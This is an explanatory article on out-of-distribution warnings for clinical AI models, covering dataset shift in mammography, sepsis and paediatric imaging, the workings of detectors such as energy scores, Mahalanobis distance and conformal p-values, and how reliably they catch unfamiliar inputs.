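# Out-of-distribution warnings for clinical AI: how they work, what they change, and how they differ from better accuracy

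## What is an out-of-distribution warning?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) warning tells the user of a clinical AI model that an input does not resemble the model's training data. Researchers call inputs that do resemble the training data "in-distribution". An OOD input might be an X-ray from a scanner the developers never had, or a photograph of a disease for which the model has no label. The model will usually produce an answer anyway, and that answer may not look odd. A separate piece of software, the OOD detector, scores how unfamiliar each input is. If the score passes a cut-off, the system warns the user or withholds the prediction.

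### From input to label

A clinical prediction model turns an input, such as a scan, a sound recording or a set of blood results, into a score. ProFound AI, a commercial program for reading mammograms, gives each one a score from 0 to 100 that reflects the program's confidence that the image contains a cancer. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, and every mammogram at or above it gets the label "suspicious".

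Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran this program on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, which included 130 cancers. With the threshold at 23, the program flagged 109 of the 130. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, was therefore 83.8%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, was 81.8%. A lower threshold would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms, and 23 gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Because cancer is rare in screening, the program flagged about 4,200 mammograms to find those 109 cancers.

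Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare models without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that the model ranks a case with the condition above a case without it, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score rose by ten points, it would stay the same, even though more patients would exceed a fixed threshold.

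### What a good test result covers

Developers normally train a model on part of their data and report how it does on the rest. Both parts come from the same hospitals, machines and years, so the result only measures how well the model does on more data of that kind. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training data, test data and live data all come from one distribution. Hospitals break this assumption all the time by buying new scanners and serving different patients. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describes the resulting loss of performance as "an expected consequence of dataset shift" (a difference between training data and live data).

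In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested three published designs for health models on data from other sources. A skin-lesion model's accuracy fell from 92.05% on images from its original collection to 74.00% on images from another dermatology collection. A lung-sound model fell from 78.50% to 2.10% on recordings from a different stethoscope. A model for detecting Parkinson's disease from movement sensors fell from 82.01% to between 10.00% and 45.83%, depending on which of three other datasets was used.

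Part of the 18-point drop in dermatology may come from the change of labels and not from the images, because the model had learned seven types of lesion and the second collection sorts tumours only into malignant and benign. The lung-sound model was right only 2.10% of the time, while random guessing among its four labels would be right about 25% of the time, so the model was consistently wrong. This suggests something systematic in the recordings, or in how the two sets of labels matched up, more than a general loss of skill.

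Park and colleagues also gave the models inputs unrelated to their tasks. The skin model labelled every photograph in a set of faces as a vascular lesion, and it sorted pictures of everyday objects and animals into various skin lesions. The lung model classified ordinary speech, walking and laughter as crackles and wheezes. A classifier of this type divides its score among the labels it has, and the skin model had no label for images that don't show a skin lesion.

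Those were research models from 2021, but commercial products still fail in the same way, as the recent Swiss mammography study shows. According to an executive at iCAD, the company that makes ProFound AI, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The Swiss programme also used a Philips machine. At the common threshold of 23, Blum and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 90.5% on both the Siemens and GE images, but 65.7% on the Philips images. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, so the 65.7% could plausibly be anything from 48% to 81%. Cancers that radiologists had found at screening had a median score of 75 on Siemens, 74 on GE and 28 on Philips. Radiologists could still read the Philips images well, with a sensitivity of 94.3%. Lowering the threshold to 16 for that machine raised the program's sensitivity to 77.1%, which is still well short. The program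 returned low scores on the Philips images without any sign that something was wrong.

A change of equipment can also push scores the other way. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography model in the British health service. The model recommended recalling 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% for an older Hologic one. When the team then ran the model silently at 12 London sites, with a threshold based on older data, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUROC was 0.98 before and after, so the model still ranked the cases well, but the threshold was wrong.

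Hospital records show the problem too. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patel and colleagues pooled three outside studies and got 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found higher AUROCs, from 0.82 to 0.92, at four health systems using Epic's second version, which each system tunes on its own past patients. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With thresholds set that way, a patient scoring 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta.

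### Kinds of unfamiliar input

By the standard definition, training data follow some joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the input and y is the correct label, and a distribution shift occurs when live data follow a different distribution. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common forms of shift.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and use, but the probability of a label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. The usual example is a new scanner, which changes the contrast or grain of the image but not whether the patient has a tumour.

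In **semantic shift**, the input belongs to a category that the model has no label for. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of COVID-19 pneumonia, a new class of disease for models built before the pandemic. A model that can output only "healthy" or "bacterial pneumonia" will misclassify a patient with COVID-19 pneumonia, however sharp the image is.

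Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs by how much they differ from the training data. For a model trained on adult chest X-rays, a child's chest X-ray is near-OOD because it closely resembles the training data, while a scan of the wrong body part is far-OOD.

The child's X-ray strongly resembles an adult's, but models trained on adults can misread it. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained models on four adult collections to detect an enlarged heart, then tested them on healthy children aged ten or under. The younger the children, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart. Children's hearts are larger relative to their chests, so doctors use higher limits for them, and a heart-to-chest ratio that counts as disease in an adult can be normal in a toddler. The example therefore does not fit neatly under covariate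 shift, because the meaning of the image has changed as well as, slightly, its appearance. The problem is not limited to hearts. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies, 18 of which reported worse performance in children. Sensitivity for detecting small growths in the lung was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children.

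*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for OOD detectors in medical imaging, gives examples across the whole range for a model that separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using one type of brain MRI scan. Scans from a scanner excluded from the training data count as covariate-shifted. Brain scans showing stroke damage or large tumours are near OOD, and MRI scans of the heart or abdomen are far OOD.

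The borders between these categories are not firm. Gutbrod and colleagues also had CT scans of the people whose MRI scans they used. The patients and diagnoses are the same, so strictly speaking this is only covariate shift. But CT shows the shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly, and nobody would expect an MRI model to handle it, so they classed the CT scans as near OOD. Anthony and colleagues argue that no absolute boundary can exist in advance, because drawing one would require already having a perfect detector.

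Researchers also disagree about whether covariate shift should count as OOD. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey by Hong and colleagues, takes up the view that a shift matters only when it affects something the model is supposed to judge. For example, if a model names objects, a familiar object against a new background should not trigger a warning. On that view, the right response to a new scanner is to build a model that can handle it. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that medical training data are often too scarce to build such a model, and that detecting the new scanner may then do more good. The Philips result supports their position, at least for current models, because a radiologist can recognise a cancer on images from either machine, yet the program still missed a third of them.

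### What a system can do after detection

Once the detector has judged an input unfamiliar, four responses are open to whoever designs the system.

- **Show the prediction with a warning.** The clinician gets both and decides how much weight the prediction deserves. Park and colleagues tried a graded version of this on members of the public, with a score from 0 to 100 beside each result.
- **Withhold the prediction.** The clinician works without the model on that case. This requires somebody to be available. In the British mammography project, where the model was to replace the second of two human readers, Kelly and colleagues note that the service must keep the ability to call in a human second reader for cases that the model cannot process.
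- **Ask for a new input.** The user retakes the photograph or repeats the recording.
- **Alert the team that maintains the model.** The people responsible look for a cause and decide whether to change the threshold, retrain the model or switch it off for a particular machine.

The right response to a warning depends on why the input is unfamiliar. A new photograph helps if the first was dark or badly framed, which Park and colleagues expect to happen often when patients use health apps at home. It doesn't help if the patient has a disease that the model has no label for, because the second photograph will be just as unfamiliar. Asking for another photograph could also be unfair to some users. Park and colleagues imagine a skin model trained only on images of pale skin, where the detector rejects a good photograph from someone with darker skin. The fault is in the training data, which only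 the developers can fix.

An alert to the maintainers can come from a single odd image, which may be an accident, but it is most useful when many cases point the same way. A month of odd images, for example, suggests that the hospital has changed its equipment. Watching the whole stream of inputs for such changes is called drift monitoring. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) combines drift monitoring with the detection of single unusual cases, using control methods like those that factories use to notice when a production line is going wrong. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study from 2026, finds only a few recent reports of such monitoring in actual operation. Hodge and colleagues want developers to decide before deployment what should happen after an alert, including the immediate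 action and the later repair.

The responses can also go together. A system might withhold today's prediction and send a note to the maintainers as well.

### Low confidence and intended use

An OOD warning is different from a low confidence score, which many clinical models can already report. Low confidence typically means that the model gives similar probabilities to two or more labels. A mole on the border between benign and malignant can produce a low score even if the training data contained thousands of such moles. A model can also report high confidence on an input unlike anything in its training data.

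Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, describe how models that identify tumours from chemical marks on their DNA occasionally give a high-confidence label to a tumour of a type missing from the training data. This happens because the confidence figure only compares the types in that data. They collected 33 clinical samples that a model in clinical use had failed to label accurately, all from tumours outside the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that even elaborate estimates of a model's uncertainty measure something other than whether an input came from outside the training distribution, and that some of them get worse at separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs as developers add more in-distribution data.

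A written statement of intended use differs from an out-of-distribution warning because it sets rules about categories of patient and image before any patient arrives. The US medical device regulator, the FDA, publishes these statements for the products it clears. The statement for SmartChest, a program that helps sort chest X-rays by urgency, covers frontal images of adults and of 18- to 21-year-olds whom doctors treat as adults. The one for VisiRad XR, a program that marks possible growths in the lung, limits its use to patients over 21. Staff or software can apply these age limits by checking the date of birth. Such rules work only if they exist and are clear, and Laborie and colleagues cite a review in which just 4 of 213 regulated radiology products had clear labelling for use in children.

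An input can satisfy the statement and still be unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs on the roads the car was built for but hardly appeared in the training images. In medicine, the equivalent might be a surgeon's ink mark beside a mole. Anthony and colleagues note that the data accompanying the image will not mention the ink, so a detector has to find it in the image itself. Conversely, a 17-year-old's chest X-ray falls outside both of the FDA statements above, but it may look so much like an adult's that no detector would flag it.

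## How does software judge that an input is unfamiliar?

An OOD detector is usually a small calculation added to an existing model. Detectors differ mainly in which part of the model they use to score how unfamiliar an input is. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer computes numbers, called features, that describe the image in ways useful for the task. The last layer converts the final features into one raw number per label, called a logit, and a formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A detector can use the probabilities, the logits, the features or the image itself. A hospital's choice depends partly on which of these the vendor's software makes available.

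### Scores from the model's output

The simplest score is the probability of the label that the model picks. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this "maximum softmax probability" as a starting point for later methods to beat. For a model with K labels and logits f₁ to f_K, softmax gives label i the probability

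pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)]

and the detector treats an input as unfamiliar if the largest of these probabilities is low. Take a model with three labels and logits of 6, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, so the top label gets 403.4 / 407.1, or 0.991.

Softmax uses exponentials to convert a network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, so a modest lead for one class becomes near-certainty even when the input is meaningless. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top prediction had an average probability of 91%. They still recommended using this probability to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it tended to be even higher for real digits, which leaves some room for a threshold between the two.

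Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. If every logit falls by four, to 2, −3 and −4, there is much less evidence for any label. But all the exponentials shrink by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change and the top one is still 0.991.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced for this purpose, keeps the overall height of the logits:

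E(x) = −T · log[exp(f₁/T) + exp(f₂/T) + … + exp(f_K/T)]

Here log is the natural logarithm and T is a setting called temperature, which can stay at 1. The logits (6, 1, 0) give an energy of −log(407.1), or −6.01, and the logits (2, −3, −4) give −2.01. Lower energy means more familiar, so the second input is rated less familiar than the first. The top probability does not show this difference because its logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit, which is −0.01 for both inputs (−6.01 + 6 and −2.01 + 2). Liu and colleagues show the same effect with real images. A network trained on animals and vehicles gave probabilities of 1.0 to a familiar picture and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

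Familiar inputs tend to have low energy because training raises the logit of the correct label on the training examples. But ordinary training does nothing to keep the energy of other inputs high. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a model that has only learned to tell trucks from cars. If a picture of a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the model may confidently call it a truck, and neither the probability nor the energy will show that the picture is unfamiliar. A familiar input can also trigger a false warning, as when a borderline mole gets a low top probability.

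### Distance from the training data

By the time a network has produced its logits, it has reduced the image to a handful of numbers about its own labels. The features from earlier layers hold more detail, so many detectors compare the features of a new input with those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, do this with the Mahalanobis distance, a measure from classical statistics:

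1. Run every training image through the finished network and record its features.
2. For each label c, average the features to get a centre, μ_c. Then compute one covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies around these centres and which features vary together.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the squared distance to every centre and keep the smallest:

D²(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

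The Σ⁻¹ in the middle is what separates this from ordinary distance. Suppose a detector used just two features, the lengths of a patient's left and right kidneys, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that their correlation is 0.8, so that people with one long kidney usually have two. For lengths a and b, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

A patient at (2, 2) has two long kidneys, while a patient at (2, −2) has one long and one short. Both points are a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the mean, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4, for the first patient and 14.4 / 0.36, or 40, for the second. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of familiar patients have a squared distance below 5.99, so the detector flags only the second patient. Neither of that patient's kidneys is more extreme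 than the first patient's, but the training data lack that combination of lengths.

Real networks have hundreds of unnamed features, but the arithmetic is the same. *FRODO* (2019), an early medical application, used it with a chest X-ray network to reject images of other body parts.

The features can come from a network other than the clinical model. *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for a robot that holds a needle inside the eye, where a model estimates the needle's distance from the retina. The detector took its features from a separate, freely available network trained on everyday photographs. The team fitted one Gaussian to each of nine layers, using 334 good scans from pig eyes, and scored each new scan by adding up its distances from the nine Gaussians. A hospital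 could in principle do this for a commercial product without access to its internals, using only a few hundred suitable images. When the team fitted a Gaussian to the raw signal instead of the network's features, the detector let through so many bad scans that it was worse than having no detector.

The best layer to use can depend on what is unfamiliar about the input. Researchers often use the last one before the logits. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured the distance at every step of networks trained on chest X-rays. In one of the two networks they tried, pacemakers, which were missing from the training images, were easiest to detect at one depth, while X-rays of women, in a model trained only on men, were easiest to detect at another. The last layer worked poorly for both. They suggest running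 several detectors at different depths and warning if any of them flags the input, which means setting several thresholds.

Software can miss an unfamiliar input because training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't require. *Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a small experiment with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Dogs landed in almost the same region of its feature space as cats, because nothing in training had required the network to tell them apart, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the two little better than chance. Even when some features do differ, the distance also counts all the others, which can obscure the difference. Keeping only the directions in feature space that separated familiar from unfamiliar images helped considerably, but those directions changed with each kind of unfamiliar image, so nobody could have chosen them in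 advance.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* reports that Mahalanobis detectors commonly do well when the context of an image changes and poorly when the image shows a new category. This may be because a new disease in a familiar organ shares most of its features with diseases in the training data.

#### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each label's training cases form a single Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption on one network's features and found that it failed. In a hospital, it could fail if half the training images of a disease came from one scanner and half from another, forming two clouds with a gap between them. The centre would then lie in the gap, and an input unlike either group could fall exactly there.

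Sun and colleagues drop the assumption and measure distances to individual training images instead. They rescale every feature vector to length 1, store the vectors of all the training images, and score a new input by its distance to the k-th closest one. In one of their experiments k was 50, so an input counted as familiar only if it had at least 50 training images nearby. An input in the gap between two clusters of training images would have none. The method still depends on the features, so if a network gives dogs features similar to those of the cats it was trained on, a dog will have many close neighbours and count as familiar. With ordinary features, the method works less well without the rescaling. It works better if developers train the network from the start to group images with the same label tightly together.

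#### Gram matrices

Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a texture. Two images can contain the same patterns in different combinations. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places. If F is the matrix of a layer's responses, with one row per channel and one column per position in the image, then the Gram matrix is G = FFᵀ.

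Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, compute these values at every layer. For each label, they record the lowest and highest value for each pair of channels among the training images that the network gives that label. A new image gets a penalty for each value outside the range for its predicted label. If the range for one pair is 2 to 10 for melanoma, a new image that the network labels melanoma gets no penalty for a value of 5, but a value of 12 adds a penalty of (12 − 10) / 10, or 0.2. The score is the sum of the penalties over all pairs and layers, with each layer scaled so that none dominates. They also repeat the calculation with the responses raised to higher powers, up to the tenth, which gives more weight to the strongest responses.

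This method checks whether the network's prediction is consistent with the activity in its middle layers. If the network calls an image a melanoma, that activity should fall within the ranges recorded from training images of melanomas. The method can miss unfamiliar images because a subtle change can stay inside every range, and a single odd training image can permanently widen a range.

Park and colleagues chose the Gram, Mahalanobis and energy methods for their skin, lung and movement models because all three work on an already trained network and need no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

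### Separate models and ensembles

A generative model learns to estimate p(x), the probability of an input under the training distribution. Flagging inputs with a low p(x) as out of distribution often fails. Sastry and Oore recount an earlier finding that several such models, trained on photographs of everyday objects, gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of everyday objects. *Answer the Wrong Questions* explains the failure using Bayes' rule: whether x is out of distribution depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator. An input that is fairly improbable under the training distribution may still belong to it if the input is even more improbable under everything else.

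One remedy is to estimate a ratio of two probabilities for the same image, which cancels general style and leaves the content. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, illustrates how a likelihood ratio can separate familiar from unfamiliar data better than p(x) alone.

Reconstruction methods train a network to compress familiar images and rebuild them. They then score a new image by how much its rebuilt version differs from the original, assuming that the network will rebuild unfamiliar images badly. This assumption fails when an unfamiliar image is easy to rebuild, as a nearly blank one might be.

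An ensemble consists of several copies of the clinical model, which developers train from different random starting points. The detector measures how much the copies disagree. If two copies each give a lesion a 50% chance of being malignant, they agree, and the lesion may just be a difficult mole. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the copies disagree about what the training data imply. Formally, the total uncertainty (the entropy of the averaged prediction) equals the average uncertainty of the individual copies plus a disagreement term, which is supposed to grow on unfamiliar inputs.

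However, copies trained on the same data can share a blind spot. *Answer the Wrong Questions* explains that more in-distribution data also makes the copies agree more closely, even on inputs that none of them was trained on, so detection can get worse.

### Plain rules

Software can catch some unfamiliar inputs just by checking the file's header. In medical images, the header usually lists the machine's manufacturer, the body part and the patient's date of birth, which software can compare with what the training data covered. In the Swiss mammography study, a rule that warned about any manufacturer other than the three main ones in the training data would have flagged all the Philips images. Header rules miss anything the header leaves out, and they fail if someone typed the wrong body part. They can also give unnecessary warnings, because a new manufacturer doesn't always cause errors.

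Rules can also use the image itself. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, describes a filter for software that reads colour photographs of the retina. It measures 39 simple properties of each picture and passes them to a set of decision trees. The most influential properties were a round outline, four dark corners and a smooth texture. The filter separated retinal photographs from other images almost perfectly, about as well as a neural network did. It took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with at least 183 for the network. The task is easy because retinal cameras produce very uniform pictures. The filter would also pass a photograph of a retina with a disease that the diagnostic model has no label for, because that photograph would still be round with dark corners.

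Image quality is a less dependable guide. Jungo and colleagues tried a plain signal-to-noise ratio, and it did so badly on artificially damaged scans that they judged it unsuitable. It did better on real scans of poor quality, probably because of how the team had selected them.

### Learning from unfamiliar examples

Unlike the developers of most of the methods above, VUNO's developers trained their filter on both familiar and unfamiliar images, including brain scans, chest X-rays and pictures of teeth. This makes sense if a developer knows what is likely to go wrong. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, point out that hospital systems sometimes send scans of the wrong body part to lung software, and that other chest diseases can look like tumours. The model they wanted to protect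 outlines lung tumours on CT scans, and it usually outlines something tumour-like even when the scan is unfamiliar. Their detector takes features from the area around that supposed tumour and passes them to decision trees trained on as few as 20 lung cancer scans and 20 others. Looking only near the outline helps the detector tell lung cancer from other diseases in the same organ, because the rest of the chest looks much the same in both groups of scans.

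A detector trained on examples of unfamiliar scans may learn to recognize only those examples. Jungo and colleagues trained one on eye scans with four types of artificial damage. It did well when the test included the same types, but less well on types it had not seen. On real bad scans, it did much worse than the Mahalanobis detector. But Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan found that their detector also worked on two groups of patients it had never seen, when they averaged several versions trained on different unfamiliar scans.

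Developers can also include the unfamiliar examples when training the clinical model itself, teaching it to spread its probabilities evenly over the labels for such inputs. This method is called outlier exposure. In an experiment with everyday photographs, *Answer the Wrong Questions* found that it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images (familiar subjects that look different from those in training), which the model could otherwise have handled. If a new scanner changes how a hospital's images look, the hospital might get more warnings and worse predictions.

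The practical requirements of the methods differ a good deal:

| Method | Access to the clinical model | What it uses from the training data | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output probabilities | Nothing | None |
| Energy score | Logits | Nothing | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features (or a separate network) | A centre per label and a covariance matrix | None |
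| Nearest neighbours | Features | A stored vector for every training image | None |
| Gram matrices | Features at every layer | Lowest and highest values per label | None |
| Generative or reconstruction model | None | The images | A separate model |
| Ensemble | Full control of training | The images and labels | Several copies of the model |
| Plain rules | None | A description of what the data covered | None, or a small classifier |

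### From a score to a warning

Developers must still choose the score above which an input counts as unfamiliar. They usually do this using only in-distribution cases, setting aside some that neither the model nor the detector has used, scoring them, and placing the threshold so that 95% pass. With 1,000 such cases, they would rank the scores from least to most strange and put the threshold just above the 950th. Using training cases instead would make the threshold too strict for new patients of the same kind, because the detector already fits the training cases closely.

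If the threshold is set to pass 95% of a set-aside sample of familiar cases, about 5% of the familiar cases in daily use will trigger false warnings, as long as they resemble the sample. A department with 200 familiar scans a day would get about 10 false warnings. A threshold that passes 99% would cut these to about two, but it would also let more unfamiliar scans through without a warning. Familiar data can't be used to estimate how many more, because that depends on which unfamiliar scans the department receives.

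Developers can also collect unfamiliar cases and set the threshold where it best separates the two groups, but the result then depends on which unfamiliar cases they collect. A skin model's threshold could be high enough to miss most unlisted skin diseases and still catch every photograph of a face. Anthony and Kamnitsas found a similar problem when they combined distances from several layers. The weights that best detected a grey square pasted onto an X-ray made the detector worse at detecting a white ring. Developers also have plenty of familiar cases, whereas nobody can list every unfamiliar input that might arrive. Fixed thresholds based on both groups, like the one in VUNO's filter, suit tasks where the likely unfamiliar inputs are known.

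#### Conformal p-values

A raw score of 40 or −2.01 means little to anyone who hasn't seen the other scores. Conformal p-values, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study in detail, put any strangeness score on a common scale. The developer scores n familiar cases that played no part in training, called the calibration set. For a new input,

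p = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as strange as the new input) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 199 calibration cases and three are at least as strange as the new scan. Then p = (1 + 3) / (199 + 1) = 4/200 = 0.02. If the new scan is familiar, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 200 cases, so it has a 2% chance of being among the strangest four. A system that warns whenever p is 0.05 or less would warn here. The 2% is not the probability that the scan is familiar, which also depends on how often unfamiliar scans arrive.

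The promised limit on the false-warning rate holds for any score, without assuming a Gaussian distribution. It requires only that the calibration cases and the new familiar cases come independently from the same distribution. A useless score won't help find unfamiliar inputs, but it will still keep false warnings within the limit. The calibration set must also be large enough for the chosen cut-off. With 199 cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, so a cut-off of 0.001 would never produce a warning.

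The promised false-warning rate is an average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn, and a hospital has only one. With 199 calibration cases and a cut-off of 0.05, the true rate at a given hospital would typically be between 2.4% and 8.4%. Bates and colleagues write that some researchers will have "unlucky" calibration data, and the same applies to hospitals, some of which will get too many false warnings every day. They offer a stricter p-value whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but which is somewhat less able to detect unfamiliar inputs.

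*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why unfamiliar cases left in the calibration set by accident have the opposite effect, making the p-values too large. If ten of the 199 calibration scans show the wrong body part and have very high scores, any new scan that scores below all ten gets a p-value of at least 11/200, or 0.055, so it doesn't trigger a warning at the 0.05 threshold.

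The sepsis model COMPOSER uses a conformal check of this kind to mark some patients "indeterminate" (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*).

### Asking a physician about borderline cases

All these thresholds stay where the developers put them. Some newer detectors adjust themselves during use, based on the unlabelled images that come in, but errors can build up if nobody checks the adjustments. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, propose to have physicians check a few. Their method sits on top of any existing detector and doesn't retrain anything. Scores here run the other way, so a high score means familiar. For each new image, the system goes through these steps:

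1. **Score the image.** The existing detector gives it a score, s.
2. **Correct the score.** The system compares the image's features with those of images that physicians have already judged, and moves s up or down.
3. **Find the borderline.** It looks at all the scores so far and finds the cut that best divides them into a low group and a high group.
4. **Decide whether to ask.** If the score falls just above the cut and the budget allows, the system requests a physician's opinion. The budget in the main experiments was 5% of all images.
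5. **Store the answer.** The physician gives a diagnosis, or says whether the image is within the model's intended scope. The system translates this into "familiar" or "unfamiliar" and stores the image's features in the matching collection, for use on later images only.

The system sends queries only about images that score just above the cutoff, on the familiar side, because Ye and colleagues consider accepting an unfamiliar image as familiar the most dangerous error. The width of this band is the first-percentile score minus the lowest score so far, so it changes as images arrive.

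The correction in the second step is

corrected score = s + β(δ + H)

where δ is the image's similarity to the closest confirmed familiar image minus its similarity to the closest confirmed unfamiliar one. H is an extra push for close matches. If either similarity is at least 0.8, H is +1 when the familiar match is closer and −1 when the unfamiliar match is closer. Otherwise it is 0. The factor β sets the strength of the whole correction, and was 0.08 in the experiments.

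Suppose the system warns when a score is below 0.55, and a new skin image scores 0.60. Its similarity is 0.9 to an image that a physician has placed outside the model's labels, and 0.5 to the closest confirmed familiar image. Then δ is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, H is −1, and the correction is 0.08 × (−1.4), or about −0.11. The score falls to 0.49, so the system warns. If the similarities had been 0.7 and 0.6, H would have been 0 and the score would have dropped by only 0.008.

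On four collections of medical images, adding CHILD to an existing detector cut the average FPR95 from 73% to 60%. The test used the images' existing labels in place of physicians' answers, so every answer was immediate and matched the benchmark. In a clinic, a mistaken diagnosis would also be stored, and would push the scores of similar images in the wrong direction from then on.

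## How reliably do detectors catch unfamiliar clinical inputs?

Detectors catch almost every input that is clearly the wrong kind, such as a holiday photograph sent to a model that reads brain scans. They do far worse on images that look familiar but show a disease the model has no label for. In some tests, they fail to flag most of these images.

Many of these tests report FPR95, which stands for "false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate". The testers set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution cases pass, then measure the share of OOD cases that also pass. A perfect detector scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 95%, because it passes 95% of all cases. "Positive" here means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD case that the detector accepts, not a false warning.

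### Inputs of the wrong kind

VUNO's filter for retinal photographs reached an AUROC of 1.000. On a separate set of 15,234 images, it was 99.9% accurate at its fastest setting, or roughly 15 mistakes. But *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists the same two collections, of skin photographs and endoscopy images, under both the training data and the separate test. The result is therefore weak evidence that the filter would catch kinds of wrong pictures the developers didn't anticipate.

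*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (Gupta and Monga, 2026) describes a web application that sorts brain scans into three types of tumour and "no tumour". It runs two checks on each image. The first rejects colour pictures by testing whether the red, green and blue values are nearly equal, as they are in a grey scan. The second rejects an image if its Mahalanobis distance is too large, its top probability is below 0.80, or its probabilities are spread too evenly over the labels.

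Gupta and Monga tried this on 50 brain MRI images and 50 other images, including photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. The two checks together were right on 99 of the 100. The colour check alone was right on 97, so the test mostly measured whether software can recognise a colour picture. Gupta and Monga call the test preliminary and acknowledge that it leaves out harder cases, such as brain CT, ultrasound and damaged MRI images. The test is also so small that even a detector that caught all 50 unfamiliar images could have a true miss rate of up to 7%.

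Telling a side view of the chest from a front view is harder, because both show the same organs. In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) trained a generative adversarial network to produce realistic X-rays, using front views only. For each new X-ray, their system searches for the closest image the network can produce. It flags the X-ray if the two differ too much on a statistical test.

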